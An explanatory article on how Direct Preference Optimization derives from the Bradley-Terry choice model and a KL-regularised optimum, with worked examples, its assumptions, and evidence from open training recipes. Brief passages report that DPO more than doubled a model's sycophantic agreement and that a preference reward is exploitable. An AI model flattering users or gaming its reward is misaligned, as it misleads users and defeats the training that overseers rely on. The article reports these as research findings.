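# Does the Bradley-Terry model with a KL-regularised optimum capture human preferences, and when does DPO fail?

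## How DPO is derived from paired comparisons, and what it assumes

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains language models on comparisons between responses. Each training example consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as better, and training shifts probability towards the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the original ChatGPT. DPO is derived from a statistical model of choice that dates from the 1920s and a formula for the best policy that training could produce, so any errors in either carry over to DPO.

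### Preference pairs

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is different from answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model completed it with George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and an international convention on plant varieties. Fine-tuning on written examples of good answers teaches such a model the format of a reply. But much of what makes one reply better than another, such as its tone, its length and how much it hedges, is hard to specify in advance. People who can't specify these qualities can often still recognise them when comparing two replies.

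A lab takes a prompt, samples two or more responses from one or more models, and shows them to an annotator, who marks the better one. This produces a preference pair, with one response labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Annotators often disagree, so any model of these labels has to be probabilistic. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) cite agreement rates between annotators of 68% and 72% in two early RLHF projects in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*.

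The standard account of DPO refers to human preferences, but the annotator is now often an AI model, so the data reflects those preferences only indirectly. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for DPO consist of synthetic preferences, in which a strong model rates the outputs of others, though frontier labs still guard their human preference data as a competitive asset. The preference data for the open models SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3 pairs chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters with rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion, so the label records which model wrote the text.

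RLHF uses preference pairs in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a numerical score, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. In the second stage, the language model must keep generating new text to be scored, which takes a lot of computation and careful tuning. DPO replaces both stages with one round of supervised training on the fixed set of pairs. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning gave slightly better quality in several controlled comparisons, but that developers of leading models still widely use DPO and its relatives because they are simple and allow fast iteration on the data.

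### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from comparisons, one needs a rule that connects the quality of two responses to the chance that an annotator prefers one of them. DPO uses the rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 in *Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs*. (Ernst Zermelo had worked out the same formula for chess players in the late 1920s, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*.) Bradley came to the problem from taste tests, where no natural scale of measurement exists and tasters tire quickly. The model gives each item *i* a positive "worth" w(i) and sets

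P(i preferred to j) = w(i) / (w(i) + w(j)).

Because the Bradley-Terry model gives each item a single number, its worth, it can use comparisons with common opponents to estimate preferences between items that were never compared directly. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) analyses a 1960 taste test of four variants of one product. Fitting the model to all 372 comparisons gave variants 1 to 4 worths of about 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. These worths imply that variant 2 beats variant 1 about 83% of the time, close to the 80% observed (112 of 140 comparisons). They also imply that variant 3 would beat variant 4 about 62% of the time, although the tasters never compared those two.

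It is more convenient to work with the logarithm of the worth, called the score or, in machine learning, the reward. Writing r for it, the same model becomes

P(i preferred to j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The link function σ is the logistic function, which converts i's score minus j's into the probability of preferring i to j. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 3 gives 95%. Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring i to j equal this difference.

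Only differences between scores enter this formula, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing observable. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the scores as identifiable only up to that constant. For language models, the constant can differ between prompts, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a tax question and subtracting 2 from every response to a request for a poem would leave each predicted preference unchanged. The data therefore fix scores only up to one arbitrary constant per prompt, and DPO depends on this.

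### The KL-regularised objective and its solution

Korbak and colleagues point out that if a model is trained only to maximise its expected score, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or shares it among several that tie. This would happen even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues cite experiments on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code that found losses of fluency and diversity of this kind.

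The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the fine-tuned model from which training starts. Fix one prompt, and let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives to response y, ref(y) the probability under the reference policy, and r(y) the score. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved:

KL(π ‖ ref) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / ref(y)],

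with the sum running over all possible responses. It equals zero when the two distributions coincide, and it becomes infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response that the reference policy rules out. The KL-regularised objective is then

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ ref).

The coefficient β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference, and lowering it allows larger changes that raise the score.

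This objective has an exact solution, which takes only a few lines to find. Put both terms under one sum:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log[ π(y) / (ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ].

The expression has almost the form of a KL divergence, except that the quantities ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Call their total Z and divide by it, which gives a proper distribution:

opt(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

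Substituting this into the previous line yields

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ opt).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals opt, so opt is the only policy that maximises the objective. It gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times exp(reward/β). Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence and the optimum as the posterior. On this reading, the KL penalty helps define the target policy and is not just a way to stabilise training.

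The formula is of little direct use because nobody can compute Z, a sum over every text the model could write. RLHF avoids computing Z by repeatedly sampling texts and scoring them to approach the optimum.

### From the solution to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log[opt(y) / ref(y)] + β · log Z.

The intractable Z is still there, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, so the term β · log Z drops out:

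P(A preferred to B) = σ( β · log[opt(A)/ref(A)] − β · log[opt(B)/ref(B)] ).

This substitution is the central step because it makes the probability of a human choice depend only on the optimal policy and the reference policy. The reward loses a constant for each prompt, but comparisons could never reveal that constant. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that reward functions that differ only by such a constant lead to the same optimal policy. Removing it is therefore harmless, provided that the reference policy gives every response a probability above zero.

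What remains is standard statistics. Put the policy in training, π, in the place of the unknown optimum, and choose its parameters so that the observed labels become as likely as possible. Taking the negative logarithm and averaging over the preference pairs gives the DPO loss:

L(π) = − average of log σ( β · log[π(chosen)/ref(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected)/ref(rejected)] ).

The quantity β · log[π(y)/ref(y)] is the implicit reward of response y. It is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference policy, and negative if less likely. The subtitle of the 2023 paper, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers to this quantity.

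A shorter form helps in seeing what the loss responds to. Let the margin M be the change, relative to the reference policy, in the log-probability gap between the two responses:

M = log[π(chosen)/π(rejected)] − log[ref(chosen)/ref(rejected)].

The loss for one pair is then −log σ(β · M), and its gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

∇L = −β · σ(−β · M) · [ ∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected) ].

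Training moves the parameters against this gradient. The bracket gives the direction, which favours the chosen response over the rejected one. The factor σ(−β · M) weights each pair by how badly the implicit rewards currently rank it. At the start the policy equals the reference, so M is zero and every pair gets a weight of one half. When the implicit rewards differ by 3, a pair gets a weight of about 0.05 if they rank it correctly and about 0.95 if they rank it wrongly. Beta also multiplies the whole gradient, so it affects the speed of training as well as the optimum.

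The DPO loss takes a handful of lines of code. For each pair, it uses four log-probabilities, those of both responses under the policy and under the reference. The reference never changes, so developers can compute its two log-probabilities once and store them. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default.

### An example with two responses

In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each a 50% probability, and annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time, the same rate at which the tasters in 1960 preferred variant 2 to variant 1.

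Under Bradley-Terry, an 80 to 20 preference for A over B means a reward gap of log 4, or about 1.39. Only this gap matters to the closed-form optimum, which multiplies the even reference odds by exp(log 4 / β), or 4 to the power 1/β. With β at 1, the optimal odds are 4 to 1, so the policy should produce A 80% of the time. With β at 0.5, the odds are 16 to 1, and the policy should produce A about 94% of the time. With β at 0.1, the default in the original paper, the odds exceed a million to one.

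Computing the objective at β = 1 confirms the answer. Leaving the policy at 50% gives an expected reward of 0.693 with no KL penalty. Always answering A gives a reward of 1.386 but a penalty of 0.693, so the net value is also 0.693. The 80% policy gives an expected reward of 1.109 and a penalty of 0.193, for a net value of 0.916, which is the maximum.

DPO should reach the same place without anyone computing a reward. Let p be the policy's probability of A, and let m be β · log[p/(1 − p)], the implicit reward of A minus that of B. With unlimited labels, A is the chosen response in 80% of the pairs and B in 20%, so the average loss is

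L = −0.8 · log σ(m) − 0.2 · log σ(−m).

The derivative of the loss with respect to m is σ(m) − 0.8. It is zero when σ(m) = 0.8, so m = log 4 and p/(1 − p) = 4^(1/β). This is the KL-regularised optimum again, with p at 80% for β = 1 and 94% for β = 0.5. For β = 1, the loss starts at 0.693, falls to 0.500 when p reaches 0.8, and rises to 0.640 if further training raises p to 0.95.

In all these cases, the same annotators choose A 80% of the time. Beta and the reference policy, not the annotators' choices, determine whether A should then appear 80% of the time, 94%, or practically always.

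### Five assumptions

The example works because its conditions are ideal. In general, DPO produces the intended policy if five assumptions hold. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways fine-tuning can fail, by aiming at the wrong distribution or by approximating the right one badly. Following this distinction, assumptions (a) and (b) concern the target, and RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward model shares them. The other three concern whether DPO reaches that target.

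(a) *Choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.* Each response to a prompt has one score, and differences in score determine the odds of preference. Fang and colleagues note that no set of scores can reproduce a cycle of preferences like rock-paper-scissors. Disagreement between people is a separate difficulty, and it already appeared in Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, which included a small test in which two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. In Bradley's later summary, the first diet won 1 of its 10 comparisons with one judge and 7 of 10 with the other. Pooling the judges gives it 8 wins out of 20, which matches neither judge's preferences.

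(b) *The KL-regularised optimum is the policy that people want.* This is partly a value judgement, and no amount of preference data can establish it. Someone has to decide that the reference policy is the right prior, that KL divergence is the right measure of distance from it, and that β has the right value.

(c) *The policy class can express that optimum.* The derivation assumes that the probability of every response can be adjusted freely. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out that a real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, and that DPO is guaranteed to be equivalent to RLHF only if the model's implicit reward can represent the true reward.

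(d) *The data cover enough responses, with enough labels.* In the example there were only two possible responses, so the gap between them determined both probabilities. A real prompt has an enormous number of possible responses and the dataset usually holds two of them, so the loss doesn't evaluate most of what the policy might say. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists broad coverage as a requirement for offline methods such as DPO to converge on the optimal policy. There must also be enough labels. Hamilton and colleagues give the classical condition for finite Bradley-Terry scores: however one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. A pair of responses with a single label doesn't meet this condition. If the only record is one win for A, the loss keeps falling as p approaches 100%, so the 80%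 can't be recovered from the data.

(e) *Training reaches the minimum of the loss.* DPO is equivalent to the KL-regularised objective only at this minimum. RLHF applies an explicit KL penalty to the policy's own samples throughout training, whereas in DPO, according to Raheja and Pochhi, the constraint holds only at the optimal solution. Neither the equivalence nor the constraint is guaranteed if a run stops early, or if the margin grows while the policy drifts elsewhere.

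## The case that the Bradley-Terry model is good enough

One can defend assumption (a), that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, without claiming that annotators have an exact score in mind for every response. The formula follows from several plausible accounts of choice, it gives a usable approximation where those accounts fail, and developers have trained good models with it. But DPO has stricter requirements for the scores than most applications do, so a defence that works for ranking responses may not work for DPO.

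### Noise, menus and entropy

The most common derivation of the Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as noise. Each response has a true score, an annotator perceives each score with some error, and the annotator picks whichever response seems better. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed this account in 1927 with normally distributed errors. If the errors instead follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed curve that describes the largest of many random quantities, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry model. Hamilton and colleagues recount a rationale from 1967 that errors are normal when a sensation averages many small stimuli and typically Gumbel when it follows the strongest stimulus.

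*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out what the model requires of annotators. Every response has one fixed utility, and each annotator adds a personal bias to it and chooses the response with the higher total. The difference between the biases for two responses must follow the same logistic distribution for every pair. Annotators' scores can therefore vary only around a shared value, so two groups with opposite tastes will generally not fit. A prompt on which everyone is unusually erratic does fit, because the model can represent the extra noise as a smaller gap between scores, so a small gap can reflect either a weak preference or careless labelling.

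The exact shape of the noise hardly matters for predicting choices. Hamilton and colleagues note that the normal and Gumbel versions usually give very similar fits, and after rescaling the two curves never differ by more than one percentage point. Dropping the fixed shape altogether might matter more. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that learns a whole distribution of ratings for each response, which can have two peaks when annotators are divided. A version with 32 billion parameters averaged 74.2 on four benchmarks, against 68.6 for a Bradley-Terry reward model with 27 billion. But the Bradley-Terry model did better on two of the four, and the two models also differ in ways other than their assumptions about noise.

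In 1959 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula from his choice axiom, which holds that the relative odds of choosing between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. If annotators who see three responses choose A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, the axiom implies that without C they would choose A over B 62.5% of the time (50 out of 80). Near-duplicates can violate the axiom. Suppose annotators split evenly between a formal reply and a casual one, and someone adds a second casual reply that differs only by a comma. The formal reply presumably keeps its 50% while the casual ones get 25% each. The axiom then implies that annotators prefer the formal reply to either casual one by 2 to 1, when the true split is even. Luce argued for the axiom in simple decisions, but choosing between two long answers to a medical question is complex, and he expected complex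 decisions to depend on how people first group the options.

The Bradley-Terry model can also be derived from the maximum-entropy principle, without psychological assumptions. Among all sets of probabilities for which each item's predicted number of wins matches the observed number, the Bradley-Terry probabilities have the highest entropy, meaning they are the least committed. The derivation assumes that, given which items were compared with each other, the win totals contain all the relevant information. Luce doubted that the entropy principle applied to human choice.

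All three derivations imply that odds multiply. If annotators prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1. For choices between two options, this rule is equivalent to the Bradley-Terry model, so the derivations are not independent evidence about annotators. They show that several reasonable-sounding assumptions lead to the same rule, which real choices may or may not follow.

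The Bradley-Terry model is easier to defend against the separate objection that preference data are too sparse. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by paired comparisons, had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model, whereas a typical preference dataset compares each response only once. Statisticians have been able to address this since 1973 by predicting an item's score from its features instead of estimating every score separately. A neural reward model does the same, using a numerical representation of the text as the features. Sun and colleagues proved that such a network's estimated reward differences converge on the true ones as comparisons accumulate, if the Bradley-Terry model holds and the reward varies smoothly with the features.

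### The closest fit when the model is wrong

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, drop the assumption that scores exist and ask what training finds anyway. For two responses to one prompt, let q be the actual probability that the first wins and p the probability that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. They proved that

expected Bradley-Terry loss = C + Z · average of KL(q ‖ p),

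where KL(q ‖ p) = q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

The average weights each pair by how often the dataset compares it, and neither C nor Z depends on the scores. Minimising the loss therefore finds the scores whose predicted preferences are closest to the real ones. If some set of scores fits the real preferences exactly, training with unlimited data recovers the right probability for every pair the dataset compares.

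If annotators prefer response A to B, B to C and A to C, each 70% of the time, no Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce those preferences. The model multiplies odds, so odds of 7 to 3 for A over B and for B over C imply 49 to 9, or 84%, for A over C. If the dataset compares the three pairs equally often, the best fit predicts 76% for A over C and 64% for the other two. If it compares A with C eight times as often as either other pair, the best fit predicts 71% for A over C and 61% for the other two. The fit improves for pairs that are compared more often and worsens for the rest, but in this example it ranks the responses correctly whatever the mix of comparisons.

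The theorem also applies to DPO, whose loss has the same form with the implicit reward in place of the score, as long as the policy can express the best-fitting scores. This is reassuring because a moderate violation of the Bradley-Terry model leads to only a moderate misfit. But "closest" is measured over the pairs in the dataset, and a trained policy may favour responses that resemble rarely compared ones, for which the fit may be poor.

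Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees an exact fit: given the prompt, the chosen and rejected responses come from two independent draws. Write p₊(y) for the probability of drawing y as the chosen response and p₋(y) for the probability of drawing it as the rejected one. Then the odds that A beats B are

[p₊(A) · p₋(B)] / [p₊(B) · p₋(A)],

which is the Bradley-Terry formula with the score log[p₊(y)/p₋(y)]. Conversely, any preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model could have come from some such pair of independent draws. When an annotator picks the better of two samples, the rejected response depends on the chosen one, so nothing in the design guarantees a fit. It then depends on how the annotator chooses.

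Developers can make the Bradley-Terry model correct by construction if they take every chosen response from a "good" generator and every rejected response from a "bad" one. The preference data for the reasoning models in *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on a family of open models, come close to this, since a large model wrote the chosen responses and a small one wrote the rejected responses. But the score recovered from such data is how much more likely the larger model is than the smaller one to write a given text, so even a perfect fit would not be evidence of what people prefer.

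### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to pick the best of several responses doesn't need exact scores, because any increasing transformation of the true reward ranks the same response first. They require only order consistency, which means that whenever one response is truly better than another, its learned score is higher. In place of Bradley-Terry, they assume only that annotators are more likely to label a pair correctly when the difference in true reward is larger.

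Under this assumption, they proved that a model that agrees with the annotators' labels often enough also orders most pairs correctly by true utility. The theorem applies only when this agreement exceeds 85%, but annotators in the two early RLHF projects mentioned earlier agreed with each other at most 72% of the time. If their judgements were independent, even a model that always predicted the majority opinion could match at most about 83% of individual labels. The guarantee does not cover data this noisy, though the argument may still hold approximately.

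Order consistency also suggests a simpler way to train a reward model. An ordinary classifier can be trained to tell winning responses from losing ones, ignoring how they were paired, and its log-odds used as the reward. Sun and colleagues compared this method with Bradley-Terry training in more than 12,000 runs, using six base models and two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. They took labels from an existing reward model, which they treated as the truth, and added simulated errors. They then tested each new reward model by having it choose the best of 500 responses and scoring its choice with the existing model.

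The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry training. With 40,000 labels and error rates from 5% to 38%, Bradley-Terry training did better only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. At a fixed, higher error rate, the classifiers did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels. The agreement rates above imply that at least 17% of human labels go against the majority, which is in the range where the classifiers did better.

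These results support the idea that ranking doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model, but they are weak evidence of how well that model handles human preferences. The simulated annotators chose correctly with probability σ(β · gap), where β is annotator accuracy, not the strength of the KL penalty. This is the Bradley-Terry model with rescaled scores, so its assumption held exactly in every run, and the classifiers still did better on noisy labels. Choosing the best of 500 also uses only the order of the scores.

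The KL-regularised optimum depends on the size of the reward gap as well as the order of the rewards. Suppose the reference policy gives response A 90% and response B 10%. With β = 1, the optimal odds of B to A are (1/9) · exp(gap), where the gap is B's reward minus A's. A gap of 1 gives B a probability of 23%, and a gap of 3 gives it 69%, although B ranks first in both cases. The shape of the noise also matters here, though it hardly affected predicted choices. If annotators prefer one response 99% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies a gap of 4.6, while Thurstone's normal errors imply about 4.0 on the same scale. With even reference odds and β = 1, the optimal odds are 99 to 1 under Bradley-Terry and about 52 to 1 under Thurstone.

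The argument partly holds when β is very small. With β at 0.1, a gap of 1 gives B more than 99.9% of the probability, and a larger gap changes almost nothing. Order is enough when the gaps are large compared with β and the reference policy doesn't make the better response too improbable. Otherwise, DPO also needs the sizes of the gaps to be right. Sun and colleagues found that comparing responses to different prompts produced better reward models, especially when responses to the same prompt were alike. DPO can't use such comparisons because the term β · log Z cancels only between responses to the same prompt.

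### What open training recipes use

The practical defence is that DPO has worked. The best-documented early case is *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a recipe of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. An early test started from a model with an average benchmark score of 55.7. Standard DPO with β = 0.1 lowered the score to 55.2. The best result, 57.3, came from length-normalised DPO, which divides each response's log-probability ratio by its length in tokens. The comparison was uneven because it tried one setting for standard DPO and six for the length-normalised loss, whose results ranged from 46.8 to 57.3.

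The final Tülu 3 models, and later Olmo 3, used the length-normalised loss with β = 5. For a 500-token response, this has the same effect as a β of 0.01 in the standard loss, so it is not directly comparable with the original 0.1. Other open work has used similar values. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), the source of Olmo 3's method of pairing a strong model with a weak one, tried only 5 and 10. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, used 5 for seven of its eight models.

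Average scores rose after the DPO stage at every size shown here. The rows use different benchmarks, so only the changes within a row are meaningful.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 70.1 | 72.7 | 74.1 |

The developers of Olmo 3 Think 7B also tried skipping DPO. The model scored 71.9 with SFT followed by RLVR, and 74.1 with DPO in between, although each figure comes from a single run. A second experiment, on a development version, tested whether the comparisons themselves helped. Further supervised training on the chosen responses alone cut the average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same responses paired with weaker ones raised it to 72.9. For Tülu 3, the developers compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual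 reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. With little tuning, PPO scored slightly lower than DPO, and it took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with about 4 hours on one for DPO.

DPO made some results worse, which the averages don't show. It reduced the safety score of Tülu 3 70B from 94.4 to 89.0 and made Olmo 3 Think slightly less precise at following instructions. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR. Training only on pairs of responses from a strong and a weak model raised the rate more than training only on pairs labelled by a GPT judge.

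This record is weaker evidence for the Bradley-Terry model than it looks. Much of the data was synthetic, and for Olmo 3 Think it came from two separate generators, so the gains don't depend on human choices following Bradley-Terry. Length normalisation also changes the target, because the policy that minimises the modified loss is not the KL-regularised optimum unless all responses have the same length. The recipes show that a logistic loss on contrasting responses is useful, which could be true even if the derivation of DPO were wrong.

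Several recipes from 2026 leave DPO out. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) follows supervised training with two stages of reinforcement learning on tasks and then a separate RLHF stage. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adds on-policy distillation, in which the model being trained generates text and specialised teacher models score it. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) uses the same technique for the larger of its two models. But DPO is still in use. *WildTrace* (October 2026), a study of how to detect training data, trained Olmo 3 7B with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, again with β at 5.

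A training recipe without DPO can still use learned preferences. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe with supervised training, six reinforcement learning stages and a final RLHF stage. The RLHF stage raised the model's win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Chang and colleagues put it last because they considered its preference reward the easiest to exploit and wanted the model to train against it as briefly as possible.

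## The case that one score per response cannot represent human preferences

Critics of the Bradley-Terry model doubt that a group's preferences obey its rule that odds multiply. Some patterns of preference fit no set of scores, however large the model or the dataset. Others do fit, but comparisons don't measure how much each person cares about the result, so a response that serves people poorly on average can get the highest score.

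### The triangle condition

Write L(A, B) for the log-odds that annotators prefer A to B. Under Bradley-Terry this equals r(A) − r(B), so for any three responses to one prompt

L(A, B) + L(B, C) + L(C, A) = [r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0.

Each score is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is zero whatever the scores are. Conversely, if the sum is zero for every three responses, we can construct scores by giving any one response a score of 0 and scoring every other response by its log-odds of being preferred to that one.

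*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives a simple example of preferences that Bradley-Terry cannot represent. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Each of the three log-odds is log 2, so they sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, whereas Bradley-Terry requires a sum of zero. If the dataset compares the three pairs equally often, each response wins half its comparisons, so the best fit gives all three equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. DPO's population optimum is then the reference policy, as it would be if annotators had no preferences. The loss is 0.693 per comparison, against 0.637 for a predictor that uses the true probabilities.

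When annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the response that scores highest can depend on which pairs the developers chose to compare. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that if the dataset compares only A with B and B with C, the fitted scores put A first. By the same reasoning, a dataset from the same annotators that compares only B with C and C with A puts B first.

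Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that preferences with a consistent order can also violate the condition. In the earlier example, annotators prefer A to B and B to C 70% of the time each, so Bradley-Terry requires them to prefer A to C about 84.5% of the time. If they prefer A to C only 75% of the time, the log-odds around the triangle sum to 0.60 instead of zero. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit predicts 66% for A over B and for B over C, and 79% for A over C. It ranks the responses correctly but gets the gaps between their scores wrong, which shifts DPO's target.

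Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) proved in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* that the prediction for the third pair becomes unstable when preferences are strong. If annotators prefer A to B 98% of the time and B to C only 2% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C 50% of the time. Raising the 98% to 99.9% raises that 50% to 95%. A labelling error rate of one or two percent could therefore determine the model's prediction for a pair that nobody compared.

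### Triangle-curl

Wills and colleagues turned the triangle condition into a measure of how far preferences depart from Bradley-Terry overall, which they call the triangle-curl. Computing it means drawing three responses to a prompt independently from the distribution that supplies the dataset, adding up the log-odds around the triangle they form, squaring the sum, and averaging over many prompts and draws. They proved that the triangle-curl is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds.

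The triangle-curl also bounds the loss that DPO can reach. Let the excess loss be the gap between the lowest loss that any available scores achieve and the loss of a predictor that can give every pair its own probability. Then

excess loss ≤ approximation error + triangle-curl / 24.

The approximation error is the network's error in representing the part of the preferences that scores can express, and it shrinks towards zero as the network grows. The triangle-curl depends only on the annotators and which responses the dataset contains, so a larger network does not change it.

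For the 2/3 cycle with three equally likely responses, the triangle-curl is 0.96, which gives a bound of 0.040. The actual excess loss is 0.038, averaged over all draws, including those that pair a response with itself and so add no excess loss. For the 70%, 70%, 75% example, the triangle-curl is 0.08 and the excess loss is about 0.003.

Wills and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the loss, since an upper bound can't prove that any loss has to remain. The lower bound is δ²/6 times the triangle-curl, and it applies when every true and predicted probability lies between δ and 1 − δ. With δ at 0.3, the cycle leaves a loss of at least 0.014, whatever the size of the network. A more flexible model helps only where assumption (c) fails, meaning that the policy class can't express the optimum.

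The triangle-curl is not yet usable as a routine check. The theory excludes pairs on which annotators are unanimous, because their log-odds are infinite, and Wills and colleagues leave a practical estimator to future work. A single label per pair is also not enough to determine the log-odds.

A higher loss also does not necessarily mean worse behaviour. Wills and colleagues measure behaviour by how often the policy shifts the odds, relative to the reference, towards the response that annotators prefer. In the 70%, 70%, 75% example, the best fit does this for all three pairs, so the misfit does not worsen behaviour by this measure. In the cycle, no set of scores can shift the odds towards the preferred response for more than two of the three pairs.

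### How consistent people form an inconsistent group

Each of these violations can occur even when everyone is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet explained why in 1785, and Pásztor and colleagues apply his example to annotators. Suppose three equal-sized groups rank three responses as follows.

| Share of annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | A | B | C |
| One third | B | C | A |
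| One third | C | A | B |

Two thirds of the annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, which is the 2/3 cycle again. The majority preferences still form a cycle when the groups are unequal, as long as each group contains less than half of the annotators.

Pooled preferences can fail to fit the Bradley-Terry model even when nobody disagrees about the order. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proved that a single Bradley-Terry model can't in general represent a mixture of several. Suppose half of the annotators are careful and prefer A to B by 9 to 1 and B to C by 9 to 1, and therefore A to C by 81 to 1. The other half are careless and choose at random without reading the responses. Each half follows Bradley-Terry exactly. Together they prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time,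 and A to C 74% of the time. These are almost the same figures as in the example without a cycle, so the pooled preferences don't fit the model.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that with just three annotators, the probability of a preference cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. But one cycle among thousands of responses does little harm. How often cycles occur among responses a model might plausibly give is an empirical question. The answer may also depend on the model, since Dong and colleagues proved that a richer representation of the text can expose more cycles.

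### Why one score amounts to a Borda count

Training produces a score for each response even when no scores fit the preference data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that fitting one Bradley-Terry score per response to pooled data ranks the responses by a known voting rule, the Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the other responses. In an election, the Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival that each voter ranks lower.

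The reason is short. At the minimum of the loss, with all pairs equally common, the predicted wins of each response match its actual wins:

Σ σ(r(A) − r(B)) = Σ P(A preferred to B), with both sums running over all B.

The left side is the same increasing function of r(A) for every response, so a response with more wins must have a higher score. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to DPO, whose implicit rewards follow the same order. If some responses appear in the data more often than others, wins against them count for more.

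A Borda count can rank one option first when a majority prefers another. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people out of five rank red first, green second and blue third, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes first although three of the five like blue best. Bradley-Terry scores fitted to these preferences predict that 58% prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the KL-regularised optimum for those scores makes red about 21 times as likely as blue.

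Red wins only because green is present. In a dataset that compares just red and blue, blue wins by 3 to 2. The three people who prefer blue could also make it win by falsely marking green as better than red, which would give blue 6 points, green 5 and red 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators who want to influence a model have an incentive to do this.

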